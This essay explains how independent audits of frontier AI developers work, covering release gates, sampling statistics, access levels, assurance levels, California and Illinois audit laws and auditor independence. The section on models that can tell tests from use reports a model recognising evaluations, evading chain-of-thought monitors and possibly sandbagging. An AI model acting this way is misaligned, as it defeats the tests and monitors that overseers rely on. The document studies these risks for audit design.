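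Developers monitor AI systems after release to find misuse that the tests missed. An auditor can send known examples of misuse through the live system and count how many the monitor flags. This is a reasonable way to check that the monitor is running and catches familiar attacks. Nobody knows how many unfamiliar attacks the monitor misses, so the developer cannot calculate its true detection rate.

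### How controls fail

To beat a rival's launch, a chief executive can order the release manager to approve a model or tell an administrator to turn off the software block. The PCAOB acknowledges that management override and collusion can defeat internal controls, and auditors have to evaluate the safeguards against override. A developer can't eliminate the risk, because somebody must have final authority over the software, but it can make an override hard to hide by sending the board an automatic notice. Employees are another safeguard. Illinois will require large developers to let employees report problems internally and anonymously, according to Levi and colleagues, and it prohibits retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks and disclose violations.

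Other controls exist only on paper. The release manager may approve every update within a minute of receiving a 30-page report, or staff may fill in the year's missing records in December. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional because the industry moves so fast, so automatic records are more dependable than forms that staff must fill in. But an automatic record of an approval doesn't show whether anyone thought about the update. If the gate rejects nothing all year, the engineers may have submitted only good updates, or the manager may be approving everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the authority to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that authority. The developer could test the gate by submitting a harmless dummy update with a failing score.

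A change can also bypass the gate because the developer doesn't call it an update. Suppose the year's log shows the 240 updates and another 70 changes to the model's standing instructions, safety filters and access to tools. A policy that covers only new weights would miss those 70 changes, even though the records for all 240 updates could be flawless. Yet letting a model run programs on a user's computer may increase the scope for misuse more than retraining it would. The Illinois act allows this gap because each developer describes in its own framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report. A safer gate would cover every change that affects what users receive, with quicker tests for minor changes, but someone would have to check the decisions about which changes are minor.

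Finally, a developer can move the threshold when a model gets close to it. The Illinois act allows this as long as the developer publishes its reasons, so most of the restraint has to come from the company's own controls. The company could require approval from someone outside the product team and apply a new threshold only to models that have not yet begun testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which fix in advance the price movement that will halt trading. Some changes are justified, for example if a test turns out to fail models for helping with ordinary chemistry homework. An auditor can compare the dates of the change and the test result, because a threshold raised two days after a failing score needs a much better explanation than one raised six months before it.

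### Procedure and safety

Even if all these controls work, they show that the developer followed its procedures, not that the model is safe. They may even draw effort away from safety. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that wants a clean report has some reason to choose safeguards that are easy to document over ones that work better.

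Without internal controls, an outsider cannot check most safety claims. Suppose an independent laboratory tests a copy of the model and finds that it refuses every dangerous request. That result is better evidence of safety than any approval form, but it applies only to that copy. The laboratory can't tell whether users receive the same version with the same filters. It also can't rely on what the company publishes. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

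The reply is a sound argument against dropping controls and relying on model tests alone, but it doesn't show that controls are sufficient. In financial audits, the PCAOB standard requires auditors to also test the important figures in the accounts directly, however good the controls appear to be. An AI audit that followed this approach would examine the release gate, rerun some of the misuse tests and assess whether those tests were hard enough.

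## How an independent audit reaches its opinion

After examining a release gate, rerunning some misuse tests and judging how demanding those tests were, an auditor has to combine the findings into one written opinion. Financial auditors follow a fairly settled order. They agree on the scope and criteria, work out where errors are most likely, obtain access, test the controls, test the underlying facts, weigh their findings and sign the opinion. AI auditors can follow the same order and use most of the same arithmetic.

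Suppose the developer with 240 updates hires an outside firm in January to examine its claim that every update in the past year passed its misuse tests before release.

### Scope and criteria

The scope sets out which systems, period and claims the auditor will examine. The Illinois act fixes the scope, but in a voluntary audit the developer and the auditor agree on it in a contract. If the scope is too narrow, an accurate opinion can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning a conclusion about a whole company that rests on one part of it.

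For example, the 240 updates might all belong to the public chatbot, while the developer's staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. The auditor might test the chatbot with one set of filters when some customers get another. A model that behaves well in a chat window may do damage once someone connects it to other software and lets it work alone for hours.

A contract that covered only the 240 updates would exclude the 70 changes to instructions, filters and tools that the developer did not count as updates. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors adjust the scope as they work. They also want the report to list what the auditor left out and why, since leaving something out for lack of time is very different from leaving it out because the company refused.

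The auditor then needs criteria. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for frontier AI that were both widely accepted and detailed enough. The auditor of the 240 updates would probably have to combine the developer's own framework with good practice that others have published. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing pre-registration from the sciences, so that the auditor writes down its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results.

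### Risk assessment

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a clean opinion on a claim that is materially false. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it into three parts, which auditors often multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be materially false if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch the problem in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it. The auditor can only assess the first two, which depend on the company, but can lower the third by doing more work.

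Suppose the auditor decides that the developer's claim is materially false if at least 5% of the updates, or 12 of the 240, skipped their tests. Engineers are under pressure to ship, so the auditor sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. After a walkthrough, it judges that the gate would stop or catch such a problem about half the time, so it sets control risk at 50%. If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 10%.

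The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling, splits detection risk further into the chance that broad checks miss the problem and the chance that detailed tests of individual items miss it. A broad check here might compare the computing time spent on misuse tests with the number of releases. If the auditor thinks that this comparison would miss a serious shortfall 30% of the time, its detailed tests can run a risk of 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%. The auditor can then examine far fewer updates:

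| Control risk | Risk that the broad check misses the problem | Risk the detailed tests can run | Updates to examine, if all prove clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reliance on the gate) | 100% (no broad check) | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 100% (no broad check) | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |

A developer with a reliable gate gets a shorter and cheaper audit. This rewards good internal controls, but it also gives the developer a reason to make the gate look more reliable than it is.

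The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete formula, and its inputs are matters of judgment. Financial auditors have long experience of how often payment controls fail, but AI auditors have very little with release gates, so a control risk of 50% is closer to a guess for them.

Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, but fraud can make them dependent. If a manager bypasses the gate and then forges the test records, one person has defeated both the control and the auditor's check of it. Detection risk might then be close to 100% in the cases where the gate failed, and audit risk would be about 50% instead of 5%.

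### What each kind of access can establish

With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to the model and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This can prove that a model gives dangerous help, since one such answer is enough, but not that it never does. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst answer an auditor finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can give.

Black-box testers also have trouble knowing which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have switched to weaker models at busy times without telling evaluators, and have updated models during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless.

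White-box access adds the model's architecture, its weights and the values it computes internally while answering. An auditor can use this information to look for abilities that do not appear in ordinary answers, although methods for interpreting it are still imperfect. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and might include the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

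Organisational access covers test logs, release approvals, incident reports, board minutes and interviews with staff. The auditor of the 240 updates depends mainly on this access, but also needs access to the model if the audit covers how the model responds to dangerous requests.

Organisational access also helps with what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that the company has disclosed everything that matters. Under the PCAOB standard, a financial auditor who suspects unrecorded sales should start with the shipping documents, because a sample of recorded sales cannot include the missing ones. An AI auditor might similarly start with computing power, comparing the amount available to the company with its declared uses. A large gap could mean an undisclosed training run. Such accounting is technically hard, and less thorough audits would probably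 have to take the company's figures on trust.

As of January 2026, most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. They rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documents about how a company trained its model. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a leak of a model's weights could be disastrous. Other industries handle secrets of similar value by having outsiders work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and by dividing an audit so that no one auditor sees everything.

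A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and companies have often declined to promise not to. A secure testing environment should therefore hide the auditor's questions from the developer as well as the developer's files from outsiders. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company.

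### Testing the controls on a sample of updates

The auditor picks updates at random from the log of what reached users, so that the developer cannot steer it towards the good ones. For each update, it checks that the test came before the release, that the fingerprints match, that the score met the pass mark in force that day and that someone with authority approved the release. An update that fails any of these checks is a deviation. If a record is missing and the auditor has no other way to check the update, the update is ordinarily also a deviation under the PCAOB standard.

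Suppose the auditor examines 59 updates and finds no deviations. If 5% of all updates were deviations, each random pick would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance of 59 clean picks in a row would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A run of 59 clean updates would therefore be quite unlikely if the true rate were 5% or more, so the auditor can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the updates deviated. The PCAOB gives a nearly identical example, in which an auditor who can tolerate a 5% deviation rate may accept the result after finding no deviations in 60 items, but two or more may be too many.

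Five percent of 240 is 12, so up to about 12 updates could be untested even if the sample is clean. The 5% limit assumes a very large population, but the auditor has examined a quarter of this one. An exact calculation for 240 updates lowers the limit to 10.

Neither figure supports the claim that all 240 updates passed. If the developer skipped the tests for one update, a random sample of 59 would miss that update about 75% of the time (181 ÷ 240). The auditor would need to examine 228 updates to have a 95% chance of finding it.

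Sampling is therefore a poor way to check a claim about every update. The PCAOB says that an auditor who cannot accept the uncertainty of sampling must examine everything. This is easy when records are kept automatically, because a short program can match 240 releases to 240 test results. The auditor can save sampling for slower work, such as reading 30-page test reports or rerunning tests on old versions. The auditor could also read every report for the year's major releases and sample only the minor updates.

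An auditor can examine all 240 updates and still reach the wrong conclusion, for example by choosing a test that cannot reveal the problem or by failing to recognise an error in a document. The PCAOB calls this "nonsampling risk", and a larger sample does not reduce it.

The causes of deviations matter as well as their number. If an engineer deliberately bypassed the gate, even once, the auditor should ask what else that engineer could have changed and who knew about the bypass.

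### Testing the model directly

The auditor also sends its own misuse prompts to the model. If it sends n independent prompts and the model handles all of them safely, the highest failure rate p still plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, for example, the model's failure rate is probably no higher than one in 1,000.

Financial auditors use the same mathematics. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an American accounting guide, puts the upper limit on the deviation rate at 2.0% for 150 items with no deviations, 1.5% for 200 and 1.0% for 300. One deviation among the 150 raises the limit to 3.2%.

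One failure in 1,000 may sound low, but if users sent 100,000 similar requests a month, the model could give 100 dangerous answers. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean results. The limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor draws its prompts at random from the kinds of request that the model will meet in use.
- The prompts are independent. If the auditor writes 30 requests and rewords each of them 100 times, it has something closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and 3/30 is 10%.
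- Whoever grades the answers recognises every dangerous one.
- The model, its filters and its settings stay the same after the test.
- The model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

Adversaries violate the first assumption because they do not choose requests at random. They learn from each refusal, search for the rare request that works, and repeat or share it. A model that fails on one random request in 1,000 might fail every time on that one. Even an attacker who sent 1,000 random requests would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

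Auditors therefore also need red-teaming, in which skilled people attack the model under agreed rules and change their approach as they learn. Brundage and colleagues compare it to penetration testing, where a company pays experts to break into its network. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the red team fails, the auditor knows only that this team found nothing in the time it had. No formula like 3/n converts that result into a limit on what a hostile government could do.

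The kind of access a tester has can matter more than the number of prompts it runs. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with the full production safeguards refused every request on one test of biological misuse. OpenAI had also supplied an early version with its separate biological filters switched off, and that version rarely refused. A tester with only a customer's access would have seen only refusals on this test and missed the weakness in the model itself. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the same test, even without the filters.

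### From findings to an opinion

Before the auditor finishes, the developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the developer's objections, and including them in the report where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. They also expect developers to fix some problems before publication. This is good for safety, but if the report described only the repaired system, readers would not learn how the developer had been working before the audit.

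In financial auditing, the auditor reaches one of four conclusions. A clean opinion means the claim is fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means it is fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means it is materially wrong. If the auditor could not get enough evidence, it issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion and explains why.

Opinions also differ in strength. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, which an auditor reaches by "reducing audit risk to an appropriately low level", as the PCAOB puts it. It lets the auditor make a positive statement, for instance that the updates passed their tests before release. Limited assurance requires less work and leads to a negative statement, that the auditor noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. An auditor who read a summary and interviewed three engineers might honestly make the negative statement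 but not the positive one.

A press release can easily obscure the difference between the two levels of assurance. Illinois does not include the level of assurance among the seven items an audit report must contain, so auditors there would do well to state it voluntarily.

Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor has promised. Many people take a clean opinion to mean there is no fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. If auditors accept an audit risk of 5% and estimate it correctly, about five in 100 such audits could end with a clean opinion on a materially false claim. Deliberate deception is harder to find than honest error, and Brundage and colleagues judge that audits have a weak record of catching it.

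The gap could be wider for AI, because a reader who learns that a developer "passed its audit" may conclude that the model is safe.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

To make clear how far readers can rely on an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some reasoning and internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
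| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
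| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it has checked for itself, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-4, it no longer makes that assumption and borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

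Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with what accountants call reasonable assurance, and acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

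The levels are preliminary and the costs are rough estimates. There is no record yet of how often an AAL-2 audit catches negligence, so the table shows only what each level is designed to do. The cost looks manageable, since a $1 million audit would be about 0.2% of revenue for a developer just over the Illinois threshold of $500 million a year.

Audits have only recently reached the first level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Most other outside assessments at the time were short evaluations of a single model. SecureBio's more recent assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra was also of this kind, taking 18 days from first access to final report. SecureBio had the access to versions without safeguards that AAL-1 requires, but it assessed biological risk and safeguards, not how OpenAI decides whether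 to release a model.

Research on AI auditing shows a similar shortage of independent auditors. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts work together or with their surroundings. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents listed 33 qualities for auditors to assess, from accuracy to trust, and fewer than half used the word "auditor".

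Davis and colleagues attribute much of this to access, since only people inside a company can see the data and the model. They conclude that most of what they found resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. Some of the documents also contained the abstraction error. One was presented as an audit of systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the model's accuracy.

These figures describe published research better than they describe the audit market. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, before the first AAL-1 audits. The review also excluded audits of a model alone. Still, the review is fair evidence that researchers had not agreed on who should audit AI systems or against what criteria.

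### Models that change after the audit

The result from the 3,000 test prompts applies only to one version of the model with one set of filters. The auditor would need 720,000 clean answers in total to get the same limit for each of the 240 updates.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. An auditor might examine governance and security once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and leave daily changes to automatic monitoring. The report would list the model version, the safeguards and how users access the model, so readers can tell when the report no longer applies.

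Someone still has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review, and there is no agreed threshold. The auditor would never finish if every patch triggered a review, but the developer could change a great deal between reviews if only new models did. Waiting is also risky, as Verma and colleagues note, because an audit after release may find a fault only once it has harmed people.

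### Models that can tell tests from use

The limit of 3/n also depends on the model treating an auditor's prompt like a user's, and this is becoming harder to assume. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and test results. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

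A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but an auditor cannot confirm this from the test results alone, because a model that behaves well only when tested would produce the same clean answers. If the model does behave well only when tested, 3,000 prompts without a failure would limit the failure rate under test to one in 1,000 but would give no limit for ordinary use. A larger sample would not help, because this is a nonsampling risk.

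In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company also looks for cases in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but a model might recognise a test without writing about it, so an auditor should not treat the absence of such reasoning as proof that the model was unaware.

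Auditors can look for evidence outside staged tests, such as records of how the model answered people who were not testing it, although privacy law may restrict what they can read. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, AAL-2 auditors would also use access to the model's internals to investigate whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. Neither method yet produces a failure rate that an auditor could state in an opinion with 95% confidence. Until one does, auditors should report any signs of test awareness they find and limit their conclusions about the model's behavior to the test conditions.

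## Auditors' independence, registration and liability

The developer with 240 updates chooses and pays its auditor. If the auditor reports 20 untested updates, the developer can hire a different firm next year. Even an honest auditor has to judge whether a missing record is material and whether an engineer's explanation is good enough, and it will find the explanation easier to accept if it wants to keep the client. This pressure is probably stronger in AI than in accounting because so few companies are large enough to need a frontier audit. If there were five such companies, an auditor that lost one client would lose a fifth of its possible market.

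Illinois bars financial interests between an auditor and the company it audits, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor may still want to be rehired the next year.

### Remedies for the conflict

Lawmakers and researchers have tried several remedies in other kinds of audit, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
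|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | An auditor profits from the developer's rising share price | The auditor still depends on the fee |
| Ban on result-based fees | The developer pays a bonus for a clean opinion | The developer can reward leniency by renewing the contract |
| Cooling-off period | People audit their own recent work or a likely future employer | The firm as a whole still wants to keep the client |
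| Rotation | Auditor and client grow too comfortable with each other | The developer chooses the next auditor, who starts with less knowledge |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer shops for a lenient auditor | Somebody has to judge which auditors are competent |
| Pooled payment | An auditor loses income by displeasing one developer | Developers may still lobby over the size and rules of the pool |
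| Inspection of auditors | Careless work goes unnoticed | The inspector needs money and independence of its own |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act combines several independence rules for US public companies. The partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years, and a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. Independent directors, not executives, hire the auditor. The EU generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states may allow longer.

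Rotation and cooling-off periods would have greater drawbacks in AI, where few people have the right skills. Someone who can judge a test for biological misuse may well have worked at a frontier developer, or may want to. Long bans on moving between audit firms and developers would leave even fewer auditors.

Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool addresses the incentive more directly. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more accurately once researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California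 has adopted the idea.

### California's registry and its designated assessors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 regulates people who sell certain AI audits, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. An audit done only for the Illinois act probably falls outside this rule, since "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California law.

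To register, an auditor lists its certifications and the California laws it audits under, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes the information with a registration number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, so the registry is closer to a directory than to a licensing system, though the agency may add professional standards later.

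A registered auditor has five main duties of independence and competence:

- It may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a release gate that it designed for the developer.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.
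- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Its team must collectively have the skills that the audit requires.

A 2025 draft, as summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required auditors to wait 12 months after an audit before joining the auditee. The final law lets them negotiate a job with the auditee as soon as the audit is finished.

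Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication, but two auditors of the same developer could work under different codes.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must cover the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the auditee followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must also disclose anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access. This disclosure, which is not on Illinois's list, could expose a developer that kept the auditor away from important records. However, the report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

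Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency may investigate and, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, remove the auditor from the registry. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead. The law sets no fine of its own and does not require the agency to inspect auditors who have received no complaints. A developer is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, and outsiders may never see the report, so enforcement will depend heavily on reports from the auditor's staff.

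SB 813 addresses expertise more directly. The bill gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, how they handle conflicts of interest and whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but no payment may depend on the findings. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that could affect its independence.

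Under SB 813, nobody has to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) to develop or operate an AI system in California, and a completed audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. A developer might hire an IVO to reassure a large customer, but one that expects bad findings can decline, so a voluntary scheme will tend to attract the companies that least need auditing. SB 813 may matter more if California or Congress later requires audits, because a group of vetted assessors could already exist.

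### Objections to the California laws

The software industry's main objection was that California was regulating a profession that barely exists. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) said that the bills "put the cart before the horse" because national and international standards were still developing. In *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter about an earlier draft, BSA had said that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards for the work, rules for auditors' conduct, and enough resources.

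The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, and argued that auditors should face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct. The committee's analyst took these points as a reason to act. California had rejected or diluted a series of proposed AI audit requirements, and the analyst thought the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and to what standard.

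Standards for a new profession develop partly through practice, so waiting for mature standards before registering auditors could take a very long time. But the registry does not supply the missing standards. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so this provision requires little of them where none exist.

The Chamber also objected to an earlier version of SB 813, under which a seven-member commission would have written safety standards for AI in every industry. It argued that no seven people could have the necessary expertise. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, replied that independent experts would do the technical work and that a standing body could update standards faster than legislators could amend a statute. The legislature dropped the commission. Working groups that include safety experts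 and engineers from competing AI companies will instead help identify standards, and IVOs will propose their own methods.

Opponents also warned of fragmentation. TechNet, a technology trade group, pointed to a similar bill in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and feared that states would adopt technically incompatible "best practices". Under the final SB 813, the agency must, "to the extent practicable", align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar requirements. This should reduce duplication, although California cannot make other states accept its IVOs.

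BSA preferred impact assessments, in which a company documents the risks of its own system. These are cheaper and already common in privacy law, but the company still checks its own work. The industry was divided. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, although BSA's 2025 letter lists OpenAI as a member.

### Who could oversee the auditors

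The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license AI auditors. The broader draft it came from would have let a federal centre set conflict-of-interest rules, receive audit results and suspend or revoke licences. Virginia may follow at state level, where a 2026 law directs a commission to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A single official can apply one standard and remove bad auditors quickly, but a new administration can appoint a replacement who does neither.

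Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes rules for US stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, and its member firms fund it. A similar body for AI auditors could offer salaries that attract engineers and would not depend on yearly votes in Congress. However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI version might get most of its money, directly or through audit fees, from a handful of developers, any one of which could have a great deal of influence over it.

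Under direct state assurance, government employees would conduct the examinations, as they do at the largest US banks. This removes the auditor's need to please a client, but a government may still have conflicts of interest if it is a major customer of the developer or wants its country's AI companies to outcompete foreign rivals. The objections Brundage and colleagues raise about pay, speed and political pressure also apply here.

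Regulatory models can be combined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that qualified third parties test the most powerful AI models and that the release of any model that fails be blocked or reversed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

### The PCAOB's record

The PCAOB has been inspecting private auditors for more than 20 years, so its results are a reasonable test of whether this kind of oversight works. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors review selected audits, mostly ones that look risky, and publish the most serious faults in Part I.A of their reports. A Part I.A deficiency means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

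For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It was 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. Across all inspected firms, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024.

These are poor results for a profession with detailed standards, a licensing system and two decades of inspections. The failure rate for all audits is probably lower, since inspectors focus on audits likely to have problems. But the inspections also revealed these failures, whereas AI auditors in Illinois could have a similar failure rate without anyone knowing.

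In 2025 the Big Four's rate fell to 8%. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the fall may be due more to the regulator than to the firms. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the odds of random variation alone producing so large a drop from 2024 are about one in 14,000. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. The four inspection reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but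 acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

Enforcement figures also point to a weaker regulator. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026). *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, instead attributes the lower deficiency rates to progress on problems that earlier inspections found. The regulator's staff also saw improvement across a broad range of firms, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, but the regulator's own rigour is in doubt.

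Both explanations may be partly right, and the published rate doesn't show how much each contributes. An inspector of AI auditors would have the same problem unless it also published how it selected audits and how many findings it withdrew after firms objected. Stable funding would also help such an inspector. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

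### Independence from the auditee's model and records

The standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. It adds requirements on AI auditors' competence to the general rules for certification bodies. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against the standard, which gives this part of the market some outside oversight.

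Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that the standard deals with only one kind of independence, the auditor's freedom from improper influence. Auditors increasingly use AI agents to do part of the work. If the auditor of the 240 updates uses the developer's own model to read the test reports, the model may overlook the same faults twice. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

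| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What AI do auditor and auditee share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | The same model, tools and hosting | The AI system under audit |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that falsifies a record before signing it |
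| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 on the first question, but its overall grade would be 0 if it used the auditee's model and relied on that model's account of its own actions.

The argument about shared models comes from reliability engineering, which has long studied why backup systems fail together. Suppose all reviewers that use one model miss a fraction γ of faults for the same reason, and each has a chance q of missing any other fault. The chance that k such reviewers all miss a given fault is:

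γ + (1 − γ)q^k

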